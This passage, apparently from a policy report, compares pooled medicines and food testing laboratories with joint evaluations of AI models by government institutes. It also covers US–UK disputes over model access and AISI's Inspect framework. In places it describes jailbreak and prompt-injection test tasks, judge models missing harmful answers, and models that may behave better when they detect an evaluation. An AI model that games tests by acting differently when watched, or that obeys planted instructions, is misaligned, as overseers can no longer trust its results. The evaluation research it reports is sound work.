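Regulators that ask for a tool may not use it. In the Cambridge survey, half of the authorities named algorithmic bias as one of the top five AI risks, yet only 6 of 114 collected data on bias or discrimination, and 67 had no plans to do so within two years. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that 24% collected data on how the industry uses AI. A lack of tools may partly explain why so few collected data on bias, since bias is hard to measure. But authorities may also have had more urgent work, in which case a free tool would not change much.

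Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. Many of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted more standardisation, yet they often adapted tools or built their own. The available frameworks may have been too vague or hard to find. Or audits may differ enough that auditors prefer their own methods, in which case a better shared framework might also go unused.

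Regulators may also lack more than they say. S&P Global reports that 36% of financial authorities surveyed in 2025 considered generative AI not yet applicable to their work. An authority that sees no use for a technology is unlikely to ask for help with it, even if the firms it supervises already use it.

Researchers could learn more by asking what overseers would give up for a shared hub. A hub with 20 engineers could ask 40 regulators to contribute the cost of half a post each. Regulators that agreed would show real demand. If most refused, a voluntary hub would depend on central government for its budget and might have few users. Researchers could later check the hub's records to see which regulators sent it cases and whether they sent a second.

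## Laboratory comparisons in medicines and food control

Medicines regulators in Europe have pooled their testing since the 1990s. Official medicines control laboratories are public laboratories that test medicines for their national authorities, independently of manufacturers. The European network of these laboratories had 69 members from 43 countries after an Egyptian laboratory joined in July 2025, according to GMP Publishing's *Egypt is a new Associated Member to the OMCL Network*. In much of the network's work, one laboratory tests a product and authorities in other countries rely on the result, which is the kind of sharing that saved the most effort in the example of the ten authorities. Food inspectors have a similar system, and both systems have missed serious faults.

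### One test for many countries

The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM) coordinates the laboratories. It is part of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. According to EDQM's *OMCL*, the directorate is the network's secretariat and settles each year's work with the national authorities. Laboratories from all the member countries can join audits, proficiency tests and general market studies. Only those from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) test the medicines that the EU has authorised for all its countries at once. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates those medicines, sponsors this testing programme.

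EMA's *20 years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* and EMA's *Sampling and testing* describe the steps:

1. EMA chooses the products a year ahead, usually 40 to 45 of them, giving priority to those with higher risks, such as an unstable ingredient or a complex manufacturing process.
2. Inspectors in three countries each take packs from a single batch, if possible at a pharmacy. They leave a voucher that the manufacturer must exchange for new packs.
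3. EDQM sends the packs to a laboratory with the right equipment, together with the manufacturer's approved test methods and reference materials. One laboratory tests a chemical medicine, and two test a biological one, such as a medicine made with living cells.
4. The laboratory has 40 working days for a chemical medicine and 65 for a biological one.
5. EDQM writes a report for EMA, and the experts who originally assessed the medicine decide what to do. The company can comment.

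In practice, inspectors collect most samples from wholesalers or company warehouses, because a single pharmacy may not have enough packs.

The companies pay for much of this through an annual fee to EMA for each authorised medicine, part of which funds the tests. EDQM's *Centrally Authorised Medicinal Products Product Testing Framework Co-operation Agreement*, a contract with the Czech state laboratory for 2019 to 2024, sets a payment of €2,900 for testing a chemical medicine and €6,600 for a biological one. EDQM can withhold up to half if the report is late or poor. At €2,900 per test, 27 countries that each tested the same chemical medicine would spend €78,300 in total. But the payment is only a contribution, and national authorities still have to maintain laboratories with trained staff.

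Other countries accept a result only if they trust the laboratory. For results to be accepted, European Accreditation's *EA INF 15* (2018) requires a quality system based on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Each laboratory must obtain accreditation from its national accreditation body or undergo a mutual joint audit, in which experts from EDQM and other laboratories in the network assess it. Many do both. EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines* reports 239 joint audits from 1997 to 2023, including 16 in 2023.

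Under EU law, a member state may require an official test of every batch of a vaccine or a medicine made from human blood before sale, but it must recognise a result from another member state (Milne, 2025, *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*). One test and one certificate therefore serve the whole EU. EDQM reports that laboratories evaluated about 11,900 such batches in 2023.

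In the same year, they completed about 1,300 tests of medicines that several national authorities had authorised jointly. In 3.4% of these tests, or roughly 44, at least one result fell outside the medicine's specification. PharmTech (2016) reports 996 test reports for 2015, so the volume seems to have grown by about 30% in eight years, although the two figures may not count quite the same thing.

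### Where capacity ran short

EMA complained, however, that the number of biological medicines the laboratories tested had not risen since 1999, although the EU had authorised many more. The laboratories usually tested 15 to 20 a year, which was about as many as they could handle. EDQM's *The advantages and benefits of the CAP surveillance project* (2013), a position paper from the network itself, had already reported limited capacity for testing veterinary vaccines and radioactive medicines. Pooling gave every country access to specialists, but they remained scarce, which fits the pessimistic view of pooled AI oversight.

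EMA requires two laboratories to test each biological medicine, so 40 test slots cover 20 medicines instead of 40. It originally required two laboratories so that the members would learn to trust each other's results. It kept the rule for biological medicines because their tests are complex and the results vary more, but decided that one laboratory was enough for chemical medicines.

Two laboratories do not give fully independent results either, because both normally start from the manufacturer's method. The programme partly allows for this by checking whether the method works. In the first 20 years, laboratories found technical or regulatory problems with 9% of the properties they tested in chemical medicines for people, 18% in biological medicines for people, and 25% in veterinary vaccines and similar products. Manufacturers then corrected some of their methods, which improved their own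 testing of later batches. An AI overseer that repeats a vendor's fairness test could prompt similar corrections, provided it checks the vendor's instructions as well as the score.

### Scoring a laboratory

In a proficiency test, the organisers send the same sample to many laboratories to see whether each one gets the right answer, whereas audits show whether a laboratory has sound procedures. According to EDQM's *A European Scheme Open to the General European OMCLs Network*, the main aim is to ensure that results are comparable across the network and that members maintain their performance.

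The usual score is *z*:

*z* = (laboratory result − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the test

The assigned value is the organisers' best estimate of the correct answer. The standard deviation is the spread they consider acceptable for this kind of measurement. Suppose a tablet's assigned content is 100.0 mg, the standard deviation is 1.5 mg and a laboratory reports 104.0 mg. The laboratory's score is (104.0 − 100.0) / 1.5, or about 2.7. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. A score of 2.7 is questionable, so the laboratory should look for a cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument.

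A laboratory that looks for the cause of a poor score may not find one. If a competent laboratory's results vary around the correct value by exactly the standard deviation set for the test, about 4.6% of its scores will fall outside the satisfactory range by chance. In a test with 69 such laboratories, about three would get a questionable or unsatisfactory score. A second poor score in the next round is much stronger evidence of a problem, since chance would produce two in a row only about once in 480 times.

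The score also depends on the organisers' choices. With a standard deviation of 2.5 mg instead of 1.5 mg, the same 104.0 mg would score 1.6 and pass. A rising pass rate could therefore mean that laboratories have improved, the organisers have relaxed the standard, or the samples have become easier. EDQM's account of 2023 lists ten studies, five in chemistry and physics and five in biology, but gives no pass rates. Laboratories therefore have regular chances to find their mistakes, but the account doesn't show whether they are making fewer. Following the same laboratories through tests of similar difficulty, with an unchanged standard deviation, would give better evidence of improvement.

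The source of the assigned value matters even more. Organisers can set it by preparing a sample with a known amount of a substance or by using the participants' typical result. Suppose the true content is 100 mg, but almost every laboratory uses the same faulty reference material and reports 104 mg. If the organisers take 104 mg as the assigned value, those laboratories score about 0, and the one laboratory that correctly reports 100 mg scores −2.7. A common-mode failure can therefore go undetected in a proficiency test unless the organisers know the true content from another source.

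### Nitrosamines in valsartan

In June 2018 a manufacturer told European regulators that its valsartan, a common medicine for high blood pressure, contained NDMA. NDMA is a nitrosamine, one of a group of chemicals that, based on animal studies, probably cause cancer in humans. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) traces the contamination to a step in making the active ingredient. Manufacturers used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent, and the nitrite reacted with a chemical that formed when a solvent broke down.

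The EU opened a review on 5 July, and the laboratories began work at about the same time. By 21 September, about 11 weeks later, official laboratories in Ireland, France and Germany had released three methods for measuring NDMA, as EDQM's *OMCLs release three methods for determination of NDMA in sartans* (2018) reports. Manufacturers and other laboratories could start from these methods instead of each developing one from scratch. Also in September, the EU widened the review to four related medicines, after test data had confirmed NDMA in some batches.

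EDQM also describes a study in which six of the laboratories measured nitrosamines in identical samples of valsartan and losartan, a related medicine, each using its own method. Much of their equipment had not been designed to measure such traces, but the study showed that different methods could give accurate and precise results. This is more reassuring than agreement between six laboratories using the same method.

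By then, some patients had been taking contaminated tablets for years. *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities* (Spinei, 2019) estimates a worst-case extra cancer risk of 29.5 in 100,000 for people who took valsartan made with one manufacturer's ingredient. The estimate assumes exposure to the highest levels of NDMA from 2012 to 2018 and of a second nitrosamine, NDEA, from 2011 to 2015. The extra risk is small compared with the ordinary lifetime cancer risk of about one in two, but it is nearly 30 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that the regulators applied in their review.

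Nobody had been looking for nitrosamines in these medicines. EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* acknowledges that regulators had not recognised them as possible impurities in this class. The laboratories mainly check whether a medicine meets its authorised specification, which did not mention NDMA. In 2015 they had tested generic versions of irbesartan, another medicine in the review. Those batches may have been clean, but a standard compliance test would probably have passed them even if they were not. More laboratories running the same test would not have helped, because none would have been instructed to look for NDMA.

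In 2017, routine laboratory testing found an unknown impurity in a generic version of zoledronic acid, a medicine for bone disease. This led to the discovery that products were contaminating one another at the factory and that several medicines were affected. A broad test for impurities can reveal an unexpected substance, but only if there is enough of it for the method to detect. Some impurities have very low limits. For some nitrosamines, the daily limit is 18 billionths of a gram.

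The regulators' response took years, and recalls caused critical shortages of blood-pressure medicines. The review ended in April 2019, and manufacturers got two years to examine and correct their processes. In September 2019 EMA asked the makers of all chemically synthesised medicines for people to check for nitrosamines, and in 2023 it started a routine testing programme with EDQM. Spinei warned that official testing could not replace testing by manufacturers, and that developing methods and testing large numbers of samples slowed the laboratories.

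Planned sampling seems to find only a small share of serious defects in medicines. Between 1998 and 2017, EMA's sampling programme tested more than 700 products and led to four batch recalls. For 2025 alone, EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists 553 notifications of suspected defects through all channels, of which 167 were confirmed, and recalls of batches of 11 products. The periods differ, and good laboratories may deter faults that would therefore never appear in these figures. Manufacturers must by law report the defects they find, and the first warning about valsartan came from a company.

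### Food laboratories and horsemeat

Food control has a clearer hierarchy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 on official controls and other official activities* (2017) calls for scientifically sound methods and reliable results across the EU, and it organises laboratories in three tiers:

| Tier | Who designates it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| EU reference laboratory | European Commission | Provides methods and reference materials in one field, such as pesticide residues, and runs proficiency tests for national reference laboratories |
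| National reference laboratory | Member state | Passes on methods and advice, and runs comparisons for official laboratories in its country |
| Official laboratory | National authority | Tests the samples that food inspectors collect |

In food control, official laboratories must join comparisons when a reference laboratory asks them to. Laboratories in the medicines network mostly check each other as equals, but in food control one expert laboratory can pass a better method, or a mistake, to hundreds of others.

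An earlier version of this system was in place when the horsemeat scandal began. In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland announced that 10 of the 27 beef burgers it had tested contained horse DNA. In one, horsemeat made up 29% of the beef content. Companies soon found horsemeat in ready meals in other countries, and on 19 February the European Commission recommended a coordinated round of tests. Every member state would test beef products for horse DNA and test horsemeat for phenylbutazone, a veterinary painkiller that must not enter the food chain. The EU offered to pay 75% of the cost.

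The Commission published the results on 16 April, eight weeks later. National authorities had found horse DNA in 193 of 4,144 tests, or 4.7%, and phenylbutazone in 16 of 3,115, or 0.5%. Food companies reported 7,951 DNA tests of their own, of which 110, or 1.4%, were positive. The authorities' rate was more than three times as high, perhaps because they chose more suspicious products, but the difference is a good reason not to rely on companies' tests alone. In a second round in 2014, 16 of 2,622 official tests were positive, or 0.6%.

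Coordination gave Europe comparable results in two months, which 27 separate investigations could hardly have done. It also let the Commission repeat the exercise a year later and see a large fall, although publicity and criminal investigations probably contributed too. The fraud was discovered by one national authority that decided to check beef for horse DNA, not by the shared system. Laboratories had long been able to identify horse DNA, but inspectors had had little reason to look for it in beef.

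Laboratories needed new methods before they could measure the valsartan contamination reliably, whereas a method for detecting horsemeat already existed and someone only had to think to test for it. Shared infrastructure helped with both problems once people knew about them, but it may have made them slightly harder to notice, since authorities that follow a common plan tend to overlook the same things.

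### How far the comparison with AI holds

EU legislators have already borrowed from this tradition by taking the AI Act's Union testing facilities from general product law. Government AI institutes have also begun testing the same models in joint exercises. But AI systems only partly share the properties that make it easy for laboratories to compare results for a tablet: an inspector can take the tablet away, it stays much the same in transit, and the amount of each ingredient in it has a correct value.

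The manufacturer of a medicine usually knows that a test is coming, because it has to provide reference materials and vouchers, but it cannot change the sample, because the packs are already in a pharmacy. A company that hosts an AI model on its own computers can change the model at any time, including between the request for a test and the test itself.

EU product law allows market surveillance authorities to acquire samples under a cover identity, so the small authority from the first example could subscribe to the hiring program as an ordinary employer and see what customers see. But it would have access only to the program's answers, and the vendor could cancel the account. AISI's position is even weaker, as its loss of access in September 2026 showed.

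Keeping the sample the same is also harder with AI. If two authorities test a hosted model a week apart, a difference between their results may come from an update to the model but appear in a *z*-score as one authority's error. The medicines network avoids this by testing packs from an identified batch. The closest equivalent for a hosted model would be a frozen version that the company keeps available to every tester for an agreed period. Open-weight models are more like a medicine sample, because each laboratory can download the same file and confirm that it is unchanged.

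Even an identical file can give varying answers because most models generate their words partly at random. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of one kind of request, and two laboratories each send it 100 such requests. Their results will differ by at least 6 percentage points, for example 7% and 13%, about one time in five. This is manageable because the laboratories can send more requests and the organisers can allow for chance when they set the standard deviation.

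A more serious problem is that a model may behave better when a request looks like part of an evaluation, whereas a tablet dissolves the same way in an official laboratory as anywhere else. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did something similar, with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. If a model behaves well in every laboratory and badly elsewhere, comparing the laboratories' results will not reveal it. Overseers would need other evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour with ordinary users.

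Organisers could partly solve the lack of a correct value by building a practice hiring program with a known fault. For example, it might reject women in 10% of the cases in which it accepts an otherwise identical man. Each authority would submit 1,000 pairs in which the man succeeds and report how often the woman fails. Chance would give the reported rates a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If the organisers used that figure to calculate scores, an authority that reported 13% would score 3, which is unsatisfactory.

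Such a test would measure whether an authority can find a known kind of fault. It would not show which differences between applicants are unfair, and an authority with a perfect score might still miss a fault that the organisers had not thought of. Medicines laboratories had the same limitation with NDMA.

Some parts of the medicines system do not depend on what is being tested. AI overseers could audit one another's laboratories, pay for shared tests with fees from companies, and require two independent tests only where results vary most. Legislators could require authorities to recognise each other's results, as they have for vaccine batches, though a result for a hosted model would have to expire when the model changed. They could also require companies to report faults promptly, and leave each authority some time and money for tests outside the common plan. A test of this kind found horse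 DNA in Irish burgers.

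## Joint tests by government AI institutes

Government institutes have tried joint tests of AI models, similar to the medicines laboratories' comparisons, mostly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and narrowed its purpose to the science of evaluation, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026. Members test models together and write guidance, but the Network cannot order a member to run a test, make a company hand over a model, or make anyone accept a result.

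They have run three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and a test in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025 | Four models, all unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking tasks | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, Australia and the EU AI Office for hacking |

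### One model, three scores

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise as a proof of concept. The teams wanted to study the process, so they chose an open-weight model from Meta and well-known tests that were already too easy for the best models. Their experts met weekly in October and November 2024.

One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems that each have a single correct answer. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's first result was 89.9% correct, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. If a limit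 cuts off a solution before the final answer, the software marks it wrong even when the reasoning was sound.

After the repairs, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, more than their margins of error (0.6 and 0.5) combined. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, so a different choice of examples may explain the lower British score.

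Without the comparison, Singapore might have reported that the model got one problem in ten wrong, when the true figure was closer to one in 26. The final agreement is weaker evidence because the teams knew each other's scores while they were looking for faults, whereas laboratories in a proficiency test normally report their results before comparing them. People search hardest for errors in a result that stands out, so a fault that all three teams shared would probably have gone unnoticed. As a partial remedy, the Network's members discussed registering the method before testing begins.

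On a second test, SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The test asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The American team wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason in steps, and got a score of 82.7. The other two teams used basic instructions. Singapore supplied four examples and got 77.5, while the UK supplied none and got 73.3. The teams' methods differed in more than one way, so the scores do not show how much each choice mattered. Each score is a correct measure of what the model can do under that team's conditions.

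Only the American team ran the third test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team's examples of reasoning were all in English. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and native speakers did help in the second exercise.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested whether models handle harmful requests as safely in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated these into nine languages, including French and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them all on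 Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and staff from the members checked its marks in languages they knew.

People found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually slightly less safe than those in English, except on privacy, where the English answers were worse. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest.

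The judge's verdicts differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Even a judge with a low rate of disagreement can miss many unacceptable answers. On one set of Japanese prompts, people found 111 of the two models' 800 answers unacceptable. The judge passed 59 of those and rejected no answer that people had accepted. It was therefore wrong about only 7% of all answers but missed more than half of the unacceptable ones, which would matter far more to a regulator using it to look for unsafe answers.

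The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user with a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair should be in and advised consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the test.

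The human verdicts were also imperfect. The Japanese reviewers could see which model had answered and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced them. One person checked all the Telugu answers. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they reread an answer.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds more innocent. Another prompt concerned the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, so the prompt no longer described an offence. Two institutes applying different national laws could therefore correctly give the same answer different marks.

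The exercise provides less evidence about agreement between sites. Singapore judged repeated runs in English and Japanese to be consistent enough. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts, using slightly different computing set-ups, but the main findings do not include a comparison of their results with Singapore's.

### Agents that use tools

In the July 2025 exercise, members tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks told the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or web page that contained an attacker's instruction. A third kind was risky if done carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

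The two models passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Failing a task did not necessarily mean causing harm, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed during execution. The overall pass rate therefore depends on both safety and competence, and Seah and colleagues recommend looking at each kind of task separately. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so most modest differences between languages could be due to chance.

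Two judge models did worse than the judge in the previous exercise, although the tasks and models differed. One disagreed with people 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language, and the other 23% to 41%. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges classified the request as harmless.

Translating the tools also caused faults. For example, if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could not find what it needed. Some agents also noticed that the test environment was artificial. One created a false identity for a benefits number as instructed, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have behaved differently with a real application form.

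For hacking tasks, the members divided the work. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran two open models with common settings to check that their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role. The models attempted 119 tasks, ten times each in the standard runs. On about half of the tasks in the easier set, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt could give a misleading result. However, the team found that going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce uncertainty.

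Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt led to almost no extra successes. This finding may not last, since models later needed far higher token limits to complete UK AISI's 20-hour simulated attack. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also reports that the models encountered faults in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could have solved those tasks by another route, but the faults may still have lowered their scores.

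In the full report, Model E did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, and Model F was largely unaffected. AISI's summary swaps the two results. An institute that read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models, which is a good reason to share data and code as well as findings.

### Work saved and work added

The first exercise added work, because three teams ran the same two tests and met every week to discuss them. But they found a fault that one team alone might have missed.

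Dividing up languages could save more. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one record of an agent's actions. Two agents that each attempt 156 tasks produce 312 records per language, which take 52 hours to check. A member that checks one language gets the results of about 470 hours of work across nine. Few institutes could do all of it alone, since they would need staff who read Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. But this counts as a saving only if the member would otherwise have done the work, and no institute needed to know how an unnamed model behaves in nine languages, since the aim was to improve methods.

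Taking part also required many people. The report on languages lists 46 contributors and the one on agents lists 70, though neither count shows how many hours they worked. Australia drew on five research groups outside its government department for both exercises, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A small authority without such groups might be unable to contribute.

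Reuse may save money later. Anyone can now run the translated prompts from the second exercise on Moonshot instead of paying for new translations. But companies can also train their models on public prompts, which would inflate later scores. The members also applied earlier lessons in the third exercise, adding a second judge and keeping the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that human reviewers filled in.

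### Common guidance

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement. Evaluators should set clear objectives, make their work repeatable, and match a test's settings to its purpose. They should check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, and write the main findings for non-specialists. They should also state how uncertain the results are and consider other languages and cultures. Most of these points are hard to disagree with. The members left more difficult questions open, such as how much information to share and how to test a whole product, like the hiring program in the first example, instead of the model inside it.

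More detailed advice followed in July 2026, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers four main matters:

- **Objectives.** Evaluators should write down why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and explain why the chosen test measures it.
- **Comparability.** They should always score answers in the same way. They should keep prompts the same if they want to compare responses to one prompt, but may adapt them if they want to know the best each model can do.
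- **Elicitation.** This means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities. Evaluators should make these adjustments on one set of questions and report results from another that they have not looked at.
- **Logging.** They should keep every input and output, the judge's verdicts, the versions of the model and code, and all the settings.

The advice on comparability explains the gap on SQuAD 2.0. The American team had tried to get strong performance from the model, while the others had measured how it did with basic instructions. Agreeing on the objective before a joint test could avoid this confusion.

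The advice on elicitation makes the results of small tests less precise. It suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final result. With 200 questions, an evaluator might keep 45 for the final result. If the model answers 80% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 6 if all 200 counted. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that an evaluator with a very large set can use a smaller share for adjustment.

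It also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This could well have exposed the fault in Singapore's first GSM8K result. But an evaluator who investigates only surprising scores may overlook an error that brings the result close to the developer's figure.

The guidance covers existing automated tests of models, mainly tests of their capabilities. It doesn't cover agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, so it omits much of what the second and third exercises covered. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network will give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

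The same page summarises advice from INESIA, the French institute, for evaluators with little time, money or expertise. They should first identify which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change the next step. They should then start with a light test, state its limitations, and test further only if it finds something. For the hiring program, an official might decide in advance what gap between men and women would justify demanding the vendor's data, then run a few hundred paired applications before paying for a larger study. This approach could save a small authority more effort than another shared tool would, because the authority would skip tests that could not affect any decision.

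### Joint assessments by the UK and US

The British and American institutes also worked together to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and published the results in November 2024. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Complementary tests cover more ground with the same staff, but give little evidence of whether the two institutes would get the same result from the same test.

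In July 2026 the UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company unrelated to the testing toolkit. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which shows a model a software weakness and measures whether the model can build a complete attack from it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

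This assessment was more immediately useful than the Network's exercises because it gave governments a timely finding about a named model. Its comparison with the American models is harder to check because those models are unnamed. The assessment was also politically easy because the product was Chinese, so neither government had to let the other test an unreleased model from one of its own companies.

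### American control over access

The dispute of September 2026 was over new models that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back from AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

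A senior official told Politico that the US made the request because it wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, links the request to concern about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

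This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software could reveal holes that American agencies have not yet repaired, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk that someone steals or misuses it. But Britain has the same reason to examine the model early, since its hospitals and power stations may run the same software. AISI may not be the weakest point either. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

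Testing in sequence can also leave a partner with less time. The American order of June 2026 provides for companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release. If the US used all 30 days and AISI had to wait for it to finish, AISI would have no time to test before release. Testing in parallel could give both 30 days and let them compare findings while the developer could still make changes.

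On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Butcher writes that this followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the change as a softer American position on international safety work. The reversal did not give AISI a right to test models, so this or a future administration could make the request again.

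Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The rules for its reviews are not public. The June order gave officials 60 days to write a framework, including which models qualify for review. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House showed a draft to technology companies and had no plans to publish it. Participation is officially voluntary, but a company might reasonably hesitate to refuse a review, because in June the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, as Forlini also reports.

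The White House gave no clear reason for keeping the framework secret. Forlini suggests the reason could be national security or a wish to avoid outside comment. Secrecy can be justified for parts of an evaluation. According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or get round a model's safeguards. Keeping test questions private also stops developers from training models to answer them.

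These reasons apply much less to the rules that decide which models to review and what happens if one does badly. Publishing the rules might let a developer design a model to fall outside them, but the companies invited to the meeting had already seen the draft. Institutes in other countries need to see the rules to judge whether an American review covers the risks they care about or whether they should do their own. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary.

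### From a joint result to a legal decision

The exercises give good evidence that institutes can find and repair differences in method when they share code and logs, but much less evidence about whether they would agree without first seeing one another's results. Such disagreement would matter for enforcement. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model that scored above 80 on SQuAD 2.0. Llama 3.1 would have been subject to them on the American result and exempt on the British and Singaporean ones. To prevent the company from citing whichever test suited it, the law would need to specify the instructions, number of examples and scoring software.

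No company has had to accept a decision based on these exercises. The institutes either tested models that anyone could download or left the models unnamed, and they treated the results as secondary to the methods. A vendor facing a fine would look closely at the judge model's mistakes, the translation of each prompt and any faults in the test environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid under both test and real conditions, as the Network's best-practice document points out. But the exercises did not establish whether the EU AI Office could fine a company based on a test run in Singapore, or what it should do if the British institute got a different result.

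Members could try this without imposing fines. Two institutes could test the same frozen model separately and submit their results before seeing each other's. The developer could then challenge the findings, and an official from a third country could decide whether the evidence was strong enough to justify restricting the model. Members would learn how often the institutes agreed, how long the challenge took, and whether the third country still wanted to repeat the test.

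## Inspect, a shared evaluation framework in use

Overseers that run the same well-checked program do not each have to write one, and they should see fewer gaps like the one between the mathematics scores in the Network's first joint test. AISI released its program, Inspect, as open-source software in spring 2024. More than two years of use show how much work a shared framework can save overseers and how much they still have to do themselves.

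### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the small authority finds out which general-purpose model the hiring vendor uses, and decides to test that model before it asks for access to the finished product. Inspect's documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and tests of agents add tools and a test sandbox. The authority's test could work like this:

1. The dataset is a table with an input and a target in each row. Here the input is a job advertisement with two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the target is the same decision for both. The authority writes 200 such rows.
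2. The solver is the series of steps that produces an answer. The simplest one sends a prompt to the model and collects the reply, while others tell the model to reason in steps or to criticise its first answer. The authority's solver submits the two applications in separate conversations, so that the model never sees the pair.
3. Tools let the model take actions. In this test it can open the file that contains an application and run a short program to add up the applicant's years of experience.
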